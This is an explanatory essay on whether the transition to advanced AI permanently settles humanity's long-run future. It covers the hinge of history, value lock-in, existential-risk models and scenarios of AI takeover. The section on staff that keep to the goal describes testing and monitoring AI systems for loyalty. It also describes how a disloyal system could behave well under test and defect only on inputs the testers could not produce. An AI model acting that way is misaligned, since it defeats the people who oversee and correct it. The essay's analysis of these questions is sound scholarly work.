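# Does the transition to advanced AI settle the long-run future whichever way it goes?

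## The claim and the terms it uses

Longtermism is the view that the effects of present actions on the very distant future matter more than their nearer effects. The Earth will stay habitable for roughly a billion years, and people could last far longer by settling other star systems, so longtermists look for near-term events whose effects would never fade. Many of them point to the arrival of transformative AI, which could do most of the work that drives economic and scientific change and would have effects at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. On the strongest version of this idea, the AI transition (the period in which people develop such AI and it becomes established in the world) settles the long-run future whichever way it goes. A good outcome would be permanent, and so would human extinction or a seizure of power by AI systems.

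### From the hinge of history to superintelligence

An older idea that doesn't involve AI lies behind this claim. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 he wrote: "We live during the hinge of history." He thought that if people acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would come through its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk, he added that there are probably no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, so if humanity ends itself, nobody else will build the galaxy-wide civilisation that might have lasted for billions of years. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill notes in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) that Parfit mostly asserted the hinge claim without arguing for it. MacAskill finds only one short argument, in the 2015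 talk, that a large asteroid could wipe out a species living on a single planet, so the danger falls once people live on several.

MacAskill knows of two worldviews that could support the hinge claim. He calls one the Time of Perils, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, nuclear weapons gave humanity the means to destroy itself, and synthetic biology will soon add pathogens that could kill everyone. Within a few centuries, either wisdom will catch up with technology or people will spread out among the planets, and the risk will drop. The hinge claim depends on this drop, because if the risk of extinction stayed high forever, humanity could expect only a short future, and there would be much less to gain from saving it now. People alive today must also be able to do something about the risk. Otherwise, the period would be only of historical interest.

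The other worldview is Value Lock-In, in which some coming technology lets the agents alive at the time keep their values in force indefinitely, and so direct the rest of history. MacAskill associates it chiefly with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, for whom the technology is AI that exceeds human intelligence. An AI able to improve its own intelligence might, over days or weeks, surpass the combined intelligence of humanity. It would then use the accessible universe for its own ends, unless people had succeeded in aligning it with human values, in which case human preferences would determine how the universe was used.

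The two worldviews support the claim about AI to different extents. The Time of Perils implies that this period is decisive for whether there is a long future at all, but a civilisation that survives it still has to choose what to do with that future. Only Value Lock-In implies that the contents of the future also become permanent.

Bostrom wrote in the preface to his book *Superintelligence* that the challenge of superintelligence is "probably the last challenge we will ever face", "whether we succeed or fail" (quoted in Oxford Martin School, 2014). Failure would be final because humans would no longer be around, or no longer in charge, to face anything else. The sentence implies that success would be final too, and it does not cover outcomes that are neither. It is a little weaker than the claim that the transition settles the long-run future, since a well-disposed AI might handle all later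 challenges for humans while much was still undecided. A later passage in the book makes the stronger claim, also hedged, that the first superintelligence "might well" gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and that its goals would then determine how all the resources within humanity's reach are used.

### Three premises

The claim that the transition settles the long-run future whichever way it goes rests on three premises:

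1. Good outcomes of the AI transition are permanent.
2. AI takeover and human extinction are permanent.
3. Nothing lasting lies between them: a world that reaches neither kind of outcome will not stay that way.

People usually use the claim to argue that the present or the near future is the hinge of history, the most influential time there will ever be. MacAskill measures a time's influence by how much expected good a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at that time instead of investing it for later. Whether a time is the hinge therefore depends on how it compares with other times, so anything that leaves large stakes for later times weakens the conclusion.

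If good outcomes do not last, later generations will have to defend any success achieved this century, and some of them may face a choice as large as this one. If takeover or extinction is reversible, failure is less bad than it seemed, because humans might regain control or another species might build a civilisation in their place. And if the future can remain unsettled for a long time, with neither success nor failure secured, the decisive moment may come centuries after the AI transition, when people know more than anyone does now. In all three cases the present still matters, but the claim that it matters more than every later time no longer holds.

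A defender of the premise about the middle could grant that the world might stay unsettled for five hundred years after transformative AI arrives, and then count those years as part of the transition. That would make the premise true by definition, but the claim would no longer imply that the coming decades are special. The claim is worth disputing only if the transition means a bounded period.

The three premises also don't establish the hinge conclusion on their own. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who had a chance to shape humanity's whole future but no way of knowing it. That person would have lived at a pivotal time but had hardly any influence in MacAskill's sense, because they could not have turned resources into expected good. The hinge conclusion also requires that the transition come soon and that people now understand it well enough to push it in a better direction.

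### The outcomes

The words for the possible outcomes overlap, and writers use several of them loosely.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | The death of every human being | An engineered pathogen infects and kills the entire world population |
| AI takeover, with survivors | AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, and people live on | AI systems command every army and power grid; billions of people keep their homes but cannot overrule any decision |
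| AI takeover, without survivors | AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, and people die out | The same systems kill everyone and go on building factories and spacecraft |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-run potential | A worldwide dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow keeps its subjects in misery |
| Lock-in | An event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before it | A world government gives the enforcement of its constitution to an AI designed never to depart from it |
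| Trajectory change | A lasting change in how good the future is that falls short of ending it | One great power dominates the world instead of its rival, and every later century is somewhat better or worse for it |
| Muddling through | Passing through the AI transition with neither a catastrophe nor a lasting settlement | AI does most of the work, several rival states still bargain and quarrel, and nobody can tell whose values will prevail |

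A takeover without survivors is also a case of human extinction, but unlike the plague, it leaves AI systems behind. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill says these systems would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of their own. Someone who thinks extinction is bad because it leaves the universe empty cannot object to this takeover for that reason. They have to hold that the AI civilisation would be worse than the human one. MacAskill suspects that most people would agree, but he notes that this is a judgement about the quality of a future civilisation, like a view on whether the United States or China should dominate the world.

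The definition of existential catastrophe also includes permanence. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), the series that essay belongs to, gives extinction and "permanent disempowerment" as examples of the near-term catastrophes that humanity has to survive. Anyone who calls an AI takeover an existential catastrophe has therefore already assumed that it would last, which is half of the second premise. The table defines takeover by who holds control and leaves the duration open.

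Lock-in has the least settled meaning of these terms. Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century* uses it for a society in which key matters, such as who holds power or which ideologies dominate, stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years; its opposite is "dynamism" or "instability". The strictest version uses the mathematical idea of an absorbing state, one that a system can enter but never leave. MacAskill thinks this is too narrow. He also counts a society as locked in, for all practical purposes, if its rulers could change course at any time but never will, or if it swings forever between boom and bust within a narrow range. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the world is locked in once its long-run outcome is far less uncertain than before. The table follows this definition, which makes lock-in a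 matter of degree.

Lock-in can also happen without a victor. Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* objects that MacAskill treats two processes as one. In the first, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids deviation. In the second, no one takes over, but competition among many evolving entities in a stable universe makes the fittest values the most common. The difference matters for the premises because competition could lead to a fixed end that nobody chose, even in a world that has muddled through.

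Trajectory changes include more than geopolitics. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* mentions speeding up progress, so that people enjoy its benefits earlier, and improving humanity's values before they lock in, so that better values guide people for millions of years. Such changes can be large, because a future where humanity survives but does only moderately well may fall very far short of the best it could have reached.

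### The spread of possible futures

Long-run variance measures how widely the possible values of the long-run future are spread, given what is known at a time. We can picture it as a thousand dots along a line from the worst future to the best, each standing for one way history might go. As events rule out some of these histories, their dots disappear. If the remaining dots are close together, variance is low, and it hardly matters for the long run which of the remaining histories happens.

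The spread of the dots matters, not their number. An ordinary election might remove half of them and leave the rest spread just as far along the line. An event can even widen the spread. If nearly every dot were at the good end, the start of a serious takeover attempt would scatter them. The claim is that by the end of the AI transition, the dots will lie almost at a single point, wherever on the line that point may be.

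MacAskill has used several metaphors for this narrowing. In a passage from *What We Owe the Future*, quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he compares society to hot glass that may cool and set into a beautiful or a deformed shape, or may shatter. His later essay uses a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably until it drops into one slot and stays there. He uses the wheel to respond to people who infer from history's constant upheaval that it must continue.

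The settled share is the fraction of today's long-run variance that would be gone once the state of the world after the AI transition is known. In its pure form, the claim is that this share is one or very close to it. MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, and he attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. His estimate covers the whole century, not only the transition, but it shows that someone can firmly believe in lock-in and still be far from believing that everything is about to be settled.

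The end of variance, when the outcome is fixed, is easy to confuse with the end of influence, when nobody who shares our values can steer the outcome any longer. Influence can end while very different outcomes are still possible. In MacAskill's example, a world dictator might later give up power or think hard about what is good, so many futures remain possible, but everyone else has lost their influence. Human extinction could also end our influence without fixing the outcome, if some later species might build either a splendid civilisation or a terrible one.

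People can also still steer the future when little variance is left in it. For example, if people with good values held power securely and would predictably go on using it well, an outside observer would find little variance left. Because control and variance are separate, evidence that humans would lose control for ever is not yet evidence that the future would be fixed.

### Two general arguments against the hinge

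MacAskill's chapter argues against the hinge conclusion without going through the premises. He begins from a low prior. If humanity spreads to other stars, there could be a trillion trillion people to come, and someone who reasons as if they were a random draw from all those people should put their chance of being among the million most influential at one in a million trillion. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance is one in a hundred million, and raising it to one in ten would take evidence that favours the hinge claim by a factor of about ten million. A well-run medical trial that just reaches statistical significance provides evidence with a factor of about three. The hinge view rests on informal argument about events that have not happened, so MacAskill thinks a mistake in the reasoning is more likely than the conclusion. He also argues that knowledge and opportunities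 have kept growing, so later people will probably have more influence still. An educated European in 1600 believed in witches and werewolves and could have done little about the long-run future, and people in 1920 and even 1970 were worse placed to influence it than people today. He concedes that humanity is still small and confined to one planet, and that its economy is growing at a rate it cannot sustain for long. He therefore thinks the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but he is not persuaded that they are alive now.

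Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill gets the low prior by changing the hinge claim. MacAskill's version includes a vast future, whereas Parfit's hinge is a time when humanity's survival is in doubt. On MacAskill's wording, someone who knew that they lived at the hinge would have no reason to worry about extinction this century, since the claim entails that humanity survives the century. The claim could instead say that the *expected* number of future people is vast, but then the low prior no longer follows. Let N be the number of present and future people, in millions. The chance of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/N over all the possible futures, written E(1/N), and not one divided by the average of N, written 1/E(N). Short futures contribute most to E(1/N), while long futures contribute most to E(N). If there is a 10%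 chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, that alone adds 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to E(1/N). This is thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion.

Mogensen is right about the average, and the correction removes most of the argument's force. One in 77,000 is still a low prior, but much of the remaining force comes from singling out a million people among the billions alive at the same time. If we ask instead whether the present generation is more influential than any still to come, the same assumption gives a prior of at least one in ten, because the present generation might be the last, and then no later one could be more influential.

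Mogensen questions the trend because he doubts that MacAskill has a stable distinction between spending and investing. Past people shaped the values and abilities of everyone after them, so they had great influence in the ordinary sense, and they count as uninfluential only if such effects are treated as investment. Yet MacAskill treats lasting changes in values as a possible example of direct spending, while counting time spent on recruiting more altruists as investment. Even a rising trend would not show that waiting is better, because the good that people can do by investing may have risen just as fast, which would leave the comparison between spending now and saving for later unchanged.

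MacAskill argues that the picture of AI he takes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky implies that the present is the most influential time ever, so anyone who cannot believe this has to reject the picture. The inference is valid, but good evidence for the picture would also be evidence for the surprising conclusion about the present. He leaves the detailed case in *Superintelligence* for others to assess. A low prior on the present being the most influential time determines how strong that case has to be, but it is not evidence about whether a takeover would last or whether a good outcome could be reversed.

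## The case that every outcome is permanent

Regimes have always fallen or changed, so anyone who expects one to last for ever has to explain what would be different. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the fullest explanation in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, a somewhat stronger condition than transformative AI. Their argument does not require AI that surpasses humans, but they allow that stable institutions might take time to develop after AGI.

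Finnveden and colleagues think the future is open now but could soon be settled in any of many different ways. They contrast this with views on which the outcome is more or less settled already, because humanity will almost certainly die out within a million years, evolution will push all intelligent life towards maximal reproduction, or moral reflection will lead everyone to the same goal. Another opposing view is that the choices of intelligent beings will never be predictable a thousand years ahead, which they think is probably wrong.

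### Why past regimes fell

Outsiders have destroyed many states. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also change a state without invading it. Japan had almost given up guns during its isolation but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

Leaders also die, and their successors want different things. The economist Bryan Caplan considers this by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. However, an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if people did not age. New technologies favour new values, as when farming made societies more hierarchical or the printing press helped spread Protestantism. And soldiers or officials can turn against the government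 they serve.

Finnveden and colleagues think that all of these causes of collapse could disappear. A world government would have no foreign enemies. AI systems do not age, and an army of loyal ones would not stage a coup. Once people have invented every major technology, no new one can upset the order. This weakens the inference from past collapses to future ones, because the regimes that collapsed all depended on mortal human staff and nearly all had rivals, though it does not show that a future regime would last.

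### Storing a goal without loss

A regime that wants to keep its goal has to record it. A written record can't answer new questions, so nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a moral problem that a new technology creates. With AGI, an institution could store a mind and ask it such questions. The mind might be a digital copy of a human brain, or an AI system that had discussed the goal with the founders at length. The goal could be almost anything, such as enforcing a ban on certain weapons, keeping decisions democratic or maintaining reverence for a particular religion.

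A stored mind is a long string of bits, and hardware faults occasionally flip one. The simplest remedy is to keep several copies of every bit and use the majority value. If the faults are independent, the chance that they change the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies.

Finnveden worked through an example using an error rate for ordinary computer memory, in which each bit has about 15 chances in a trillion of flipping on any given day. Over a billion years, a single unprotected bit has only a 0.4% chance of never flipping. If the computer instead stores each bit three times and resets all three to the majority value every day, an error gets through only if two of the three flip on the same day. A petabyte of data (a thousand trillion bytes) would still pick up a million or more errors over that time. With five copies, three have to flip on the same day, and the whole petabyte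 has a 99.99% chance of lasting a billion years without an error.

Fires and earthquakes destroy many bits at once, so the institution would also keep the data at several sites. If each of five sites has a 0.1% chance per day of losing its data, and the institution replaces a lost copy within a day, there is a 99.96% chance that at least one intact copy exists throughout the billion years. In total, this takes 25 times the original storage, which would be a heavy burden for all of a civilisation's data but trivial for the few files that define its goals. Computers can protect their calculations in a similar way, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer.

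The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the five sites would fail independently. A deliberate attack on all five would be a single event, which the calculation doesn't cover. It also assumes a working civilisation that supplies electricity and replaces old hardware. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that only a global catastrophe or intelligent action could destroy what such an institution needs to survive. Their arguments about AI staff and a dominant power are meant to deal with those two threats.

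### Staff that keep to the goal

Institutions today can delegate work only to people, who have wishes of their own. An institution run by AI systems would need systems that share its goal. Nobody yet knows how to build such systems reliably, which is the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version of this problem would be enough for lock-in. The systems need only be about as capable as humans. They can be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could forbid everyone else from running faster, unaligned ones. Their values need only be close to those of their makers. For example, a ban on weapons of mass destruction would still work if the system enforcing it judged a few borderline cases differently from its designers.

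The systems then have to keep the goal while they learn about a changing world. For hard decisions, the institution could start a fresh copy of the stored mind, which has had no time to drift, brief it on the case and ask for its judgement. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Because the briefing could bias the answer, the institution would start many copies, give them the arguments in different orders and let them compare their conclusions.

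Everyday work needs other methods of keeping the systems' values stable. The institution could often reset a system to a thoroughly tested state, which leaves little time for its values to change. For jobs that need long experience, such as research, the institution could have copies with less exposure to the subject approve each new design. Where drift is random, several systems could do the same task and follow the majority, much as some militaries require two people to launch a nuclear weapon.

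All of this depends on good tests. The testers would put a system through simulated emergencies, and because they would be at least as clever as the system, they could spot and remove any clue that the emergencies weren't real. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that a disloyal system could behave well until it saw something the testers could not have produced, such as the factors of an enormous number that nobody had factorised, and only then turn against the institution. They suggest supervising a system whenever such an input appears and examining its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to commit the resources could eventually build AI that was transparent enough, but say considerable uncertainty remains.

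### A power without rivals

The last part of the argument assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up such an institution and give it the means to defend itself. Natural disasters would then pose little danger. They threaten human civilisation worldwide mainly by throwing up enough dust to block the sun for a few years, and a well-prepared AI civilisation could use other sources of energy.

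Human opponents would not be much more dangerous. The institution could build enough loyal AI systems to far outnumber everyone else, so it could easily watch anyone who might become a threat. It might need to control little of what people did beyond stopping them from building weapons of mass destruction or a competitor of similar strength, and from settling uninhabited parts of space where a rival could grow out of its reach.

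The authors name three things that could still end its rule. The first is meeting a more powerful alien civilisation, though they expect any sighting of aliens to be billions of years away, even on assumptions favourable to alien life. The second is running out of usable energy, which the second law of thermodynamics implies will eventually happen. The third is an event that disrupts the whole universe, though they know of nothing in standard cosmology that predicts one.

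They are most confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by giving up growth and new technology altogether. They are less confident about billions or trillions of years, because that would require space travel once the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, and because physicists have studied the universe for too short a time to be sure how it will behave. They still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if aliens do not interfere, and they regard the arguments as fairly robust support for a probability of at least 20%.

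### Why it covers bad outcomes too

This argument mostly holds for bad goals as well as good ones. The methods that would keep a bill of rights in force would also serve a dictator, and Finnveden and colleagues name institutions with badly chosen, inflexible values as a possible existential risk. A dictator might even find it easier to keep control than the engineering suggests. MacAskill points out that rulers who can design the next generation, human or digital, could design it to support them, and would then have no rebels to watch for.

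If people never learn to align AI with a chosen goal, nobody can use it to staff an everlasting institution. Finnveden and colleagues argue that history would still probably not go on as before, because people who kept building ever more capable AI without solving alignment would probably end up ruled by misaligned AI systems. Humans could avoid this by agreeing not to build such systems. Without such an agreement, a failure of alignment removes the good permanent outcomes and makes a takeover more likely.

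Finnveden and colleagues explicitly decline to discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover, so the claim that a takeover would last is an inference from their argument. The inference is natural because the AI systems in charge could copy themselves to many sites, correct errors, check one another and keep humans from regaining power, although misaligned AI in particular might struggle to make its successors share its goals. Human extinction would be permanent without any of these measures. Finnveden and colleagues list it as an example of lock-in because it ends the uncertainty about most features of humanity's future.

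### How a single power could arise

It is still possible that nobody will ever build such an institution. For that case, the authors make a general argument that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one given enough time. They add that if the chance instead dropped to almost nothing and stayed there, something about society must already have become stable.

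The argument is sound, but it supports the view that the future will be settled eventually, not that the AI transition will settle it. If the chance of the future being settled is 1% per century, there is a 95% probability that it is still unsettled after 500 years, and a 37% probability after 10,000. The reply about a falling chance is also weaker than it looks. A society that had become reliably unwilling to permanently settle its own future would be stable in that respect, but might still become wonderful or terrible.

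Anyone who claims that the transition to advanced AI will settle the long-run future needs a reason to expect a dominant power soon. Bostrom offers one in *Superintelligence*, the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. According to EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, whether an agent has such an advantage depends on its situation. A weapon that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from every present and future attack. A group with a pathogen that could kill everyone, including its own members, would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

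*Superintelligence* argues that an AI with this advantage could form a singleton, a world order with only one effective decision-maker at the top. The first superintelligence could gain so large a lead if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose one project is six months ahead of its nearest competitor. If capability doubles every year, the leader stays about 1.4 times as capable. But if the first doubling takes twelve months and each one after that takes half as long as the last, the leader is twice as capable after eighteen months and nearly five times as capable after twenty-two and a half. MacAskill expects accelerating growth of this kind to make one country or alliance far more powerful than all the others.

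An agent with such an advantage might still decline to use it. After the Second World War, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed placing them under international control. The plan failed when Stalin saw that Western countries could outvote the Soviet Union and its allies on the Security Council. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks that many of the things that restrain humans in this position would not restrain an AI. For example, most people would refuse to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, because losing everything would hurt more than doubling it would help. An AI that valued every additional unit of resources equally would take the bet if the odds were slightly better than even.

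Bostrom's idea fills a gap in *AGI and Lock-in*, which assumes that most of the world's powers agree. That may never happen, but an AI or a country with a decisive advantage would not need their agreement. Whether anyone gains such an advantage depends on how suddenly AI improves and how close the competitors are, and error correction and loyal staff are irrelevant to both.

### Lock-in escape velocity

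A new ruler also does not need to know at the start how to rule for a million years. MacAskill imagines leaders of a one-world government who can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make another 20 years very likely, use those 20 to do the same for the next 40, and so on. He calls this reaching lock-in escape velocity. After three periods the leaders would have ruled for 70 years, after ten for over 10,000, and after seventeen for over a million.

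Doubling the length of each period is not quite enough to make the leaders' power permanent. If every period carries a 5% risk of losing power, they have about a 42% chance of getting through seventeen periods and about a 15% chance of lasting a trillion years. A regime that runs a 5% risk every decade does much worse, with less than a 1% chance of surviving for a thousand years. But if the risk also halves each period, from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25% and so on, the leaders have a 90% chance of never losing power. So they have to make each period safer as well as longer, which they could do only if the methods for storing goals and testing staff keep improving.

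The leaders can also extend their control over time. They might begin by securing only their own positions and fix particular laws later, or the whole world might agree on a few minimal moral rules that gradually lead to stricter ones. MacAskill infers that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. He thinks the framers of the US Constitution may even have passed it already. Their liberal values have lasted, in modified form, for over 250 years, and might last far longer if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on them. But the outcome could still depend on later events, such as who wins that race.

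### Could the goals change anyway?

Error correction protects a goal against faulty hardware, but not against changes that come from correctly processing new information. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and a person who learns something important may come to want different things. If AI systems store their values in a similar way, experience might change those values too.

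A goal can become unclear when its concepts no longer fit the world. An institution might aim to protect every person, and later meet minds that can copy themselves, merge or run for only a second. Its concept of a person would no longer determine what it should protect. Researchers call a severe case an ontological crisis, in which an agent's new understanding of the world no longer contains the things its goal refers to.

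Finnveden and colleagues answer that the institution could look for signs of drift. For example, a judge that has learned a great deal may contradict the plain meaning of the original goal. A less informed copy, given a fair summary of the judge's reasoning, may be certain that the judge has broken a rule it never wanted broken. Or copies may reach different verdicts only because they heard the arguments in a different order. In each case the institution could investigate and correct the system. Finnveden and colleagues recognise that good decisions often sound terrible in summary, so the less informed copies would have to be very sure before they rejected one.

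If an argument kept corrupting the systems that encountered it, the institution could choose a safe but second-best option and train simple AI systems to recognise the argument and keep it away from other systems. It could also stop philosophical inquiry and, at the extreme, technological progress. Even an incoherent set of values might then survive, because nobody would be allowed to discover the incoherence.

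These measures work best against random errors. Majority votes help much less when every copy has the same flaw in its reasoning, because a clever but mistaken argument would then persuade them all. An institution could fall for such an argument without noticing anything that looked like drift. The authors admit they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift, and they are less certain about keeping AI systems loyal than about storage or defence. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

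Banning inquiry is the hardest reply to rebut, but it also has the greatest drawbacks. An institution that halts philosophy may keep its goal but pursue a poor version of it forever, and one that halts technology too early may be unable to leave the Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. These drawbacks do not make a fixed future impossible, because a stagnant future is also fixed, but they make it less likely that anyone who cares about getting things right would choose this method.

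A further exception is that institutions that keep thinking about philosophy might all reach similar conclusions wherever they started, for example if there are moral facts to discover. Finnveden and colleagues grant that, in that case, their claim about stabilising many different values would hold only for institutions that refused to inquire.

### Would anyone choose it?

The authors argue that extreme stability is feasible but say little about how likely it is. They accept that almost nobody might want to build an institution with a goal its builders could never change. Whether the transition settles everything depends on what people and AI systems choose as well as what they can do.

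Some rulers have wanted lasting influence. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of all gods but one, but the old religion returned after his death. He might have prevented this if he had had the means. Groups with no wish to dictate the whole future might still want to rule out certain things for ever, such as the use of weapons that could bring down civilisation. Rivals could also make binding agreements by giving AI systems the power to enforce a compromise that neither side trusts the other to keep. And a society made very rich by AI could spend heavily on stability without giving up much else.

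The future might also become fixed gradually, without anyone choosing to fix it at a particular moment. People could start with modest stability and decide over centuries what to preserve. Self-interest might be enough to start this process. AI systems could think so much faster than humans that many centuries of political upheaval might fit into a few years. Rulers who only wanted to be safe for the rest of their lives would then need institutions far more stable than any that have existed. MacAskill adds that technology might let these rulers live indefinitely, which would give them a reason to hold power indefinitely.

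These are good reasons to expect that somebody will try, but weaker reasons to expect that they will succeed before others can stop them, or that whoever succeeds will want to make everything permanent. The same methods could hold a society's basic rules in place and leave the rest to democratic votes or further moral reflection. Finnveden and colleagues think that such stability could well be good. Such an institution might last for millions of years without settling what people do in that time.

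## The case that bad outcomes last and good ones may not

The methods that could keep a goal in force for millions of years would work for good and bad goals alike, but only if somebody builds an institution that uses them. Without one, a good outcome is harder to maintain than extinction, which has to happen only once and then lasts without anyone's effort. A good civilisation has to avoid extinction and every other permanent disaster in this century and every later one. On this view, coming safely through the AI transition would be one of the many successes that a good long-run future needs.

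The contrast is sharpest for extinction, if extinction is final. A takeover by a tyrant or an AI could end too, because the regime would have to hold on to power. But a bad regime might end in a war that kills everyone, or lose power to another regime just as bad, so its end would not always bring back a good future.

### A single hazard

Suppose that only one kind of catastrophe can end a good future, and that nobody ever recovers from it, which makes it an absorbing state. The hazard is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given century if it has not happened already. A civilisation that lasts n centuries has to escape n times in a row. If the hazards in successive centuries are h₁, h₂ and so on, its chance of lasting that long is

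(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

With a constant hazard of 1% per century, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is about 37% (0.99^100), and the chance of surviving 1,000 is about one in 23,000. People who have already survived fifty centuries face the same prospects as people who have survived none, so surviving the AI transition would leave the rest of the future as uncertain as before. Catastrophe would come eventually, but it could come early or late, and a future of ten more centuries is worth far less than one of a thousand.

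A falling hazard can change this, as it does for rulers who halve their risk of losing power in each period. If the hazard starts at 10% and halves each century, the chance of surviving forever is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81%. More than half of the catastrophes happen in the first century, and if there is none in that century, the chance of never having one rises to about 90%.

But a civilisation has a chance of surviving for ever only if the hazard falls fast enough that the hazards of all centuries add up to a finite total. In the halving case the total is 20%, so the chance of catastrophe is at most 20%. If the hazard is instead 10% divided by the number of the century (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), it falls towards zero, but the total grows without limit. No civilisation then lasts for ever, although about 19% would last a billion years. If the hazard is 10% divided by the square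 of the century's number, the total is about 16%, and 84% of civilisations survive for ever.

The argument matters even if no outcome lasts forever. The Earth will stay habitable for roughly a billion years, or ten million centuries. To have a 90% chance of lasting that long under a constant hazard, a civilisation would need to keep the hazard at about one in a hundred million per century. Even a hazard of 0.1% per century gives an average future of about 100,000 years, a third of the time that *Homo sapiens* has already existed.

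In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses "existential security" to mean that the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. In this model, a civilisation reaches existential security when all the hazards still ahead of it add up to a small number. The premise that good outcomes are permanent is true only if a good AI transition brings existential security. If the transition merely passes without disaster, a later catastrophe could still end the good outcome.

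### What it is worth to survive one century

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) uses a model of this kind to argue that high existential risk makes reducing it less valuable, unless the risk will soon fall. He is challenging the many longtermists who think the risk is very high (his example is 20% per century) and conclude that reducing it must be enormously valuable.

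He starts from a model of Ord's in which every century of human life has the same value, v, the risk of catastrophe per century is a constant r, and catastrophe means extinction. The expected value of all future centuries is then v(1 − r)/r. If the risk is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

If someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction f but cannot affect later risks, the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, which counts this century and the expected value of the ones after it. The benefit is therefore f × r × v/r = f × v. The r cancels because a higher risk makes the intervention more likely to save humanity but also shortens the time humanity can expect to survive afterwards. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20% or 2%, and removing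 it is worth one century.

The same result counts against the idea that the present is the hinge of history. If the risk is constant, people in every century can gain the same f × v by reducing it, so no century is special. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that people overestimate the value of preventing catastrophe when they ignore background risk, the danger that remains after they have averted one threat.

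Thorstad tries several ways to defend the longtermist conclusion. Suppose the risk is 20% per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a modest half of the present century's value if the value of a century grows in proportion to time, and 4.5 times that value if it grows with the square of time. At a risk of 0.2%, the same cut is worth 50 centuries under linear growth and almost 50,000 under quadratic growth, so growth adds far more to the value of the cut when the risk is low. Reducing the risk in all future centuries helps less than one might expect. With a starting risk of 20%, a permanent cut of a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, and a permanent cut of nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

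The conclusion does hold if we are in a time of perils, a dangerous period after which the risk drops for good. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk stays at 20% per century throughout that period.

| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
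| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The figures are in units of the present century's value. (Thorstad's text gives 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula gives 16.) The gain is large only if the period of danger is short and the risk afterwards is very low. The later version of his paper, *High risk, low reward* (2023), compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive the weekend, because a long life may follow. The second will almost certainly die within the year and would do better to enjoy the days that remain.

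### Whether the risk will fall

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall by the required amount. Pessimists think that the risk is high because people have invented dangerous technologies, and later technologies will probably be even more powerful. Taken alone, this suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall needs to explain why people will learn to manage technology so much better than they do now.

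Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad replies that neither explains how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk by so much. He considers the example of global unity. If a country with 5% of the world's population became part of a single world actor, its government would care about the safety of twenty times as many people. For India or China, the increase would be less than sevenfold. That would make reducing risk more important, but by much less than the pessimist needs. However, this calculation covers only governments' motive to reduce risk. A united world would also have no wars between great powers and no races to build dangerous weapons first, and these changes could matter more than how many people each government cares about.

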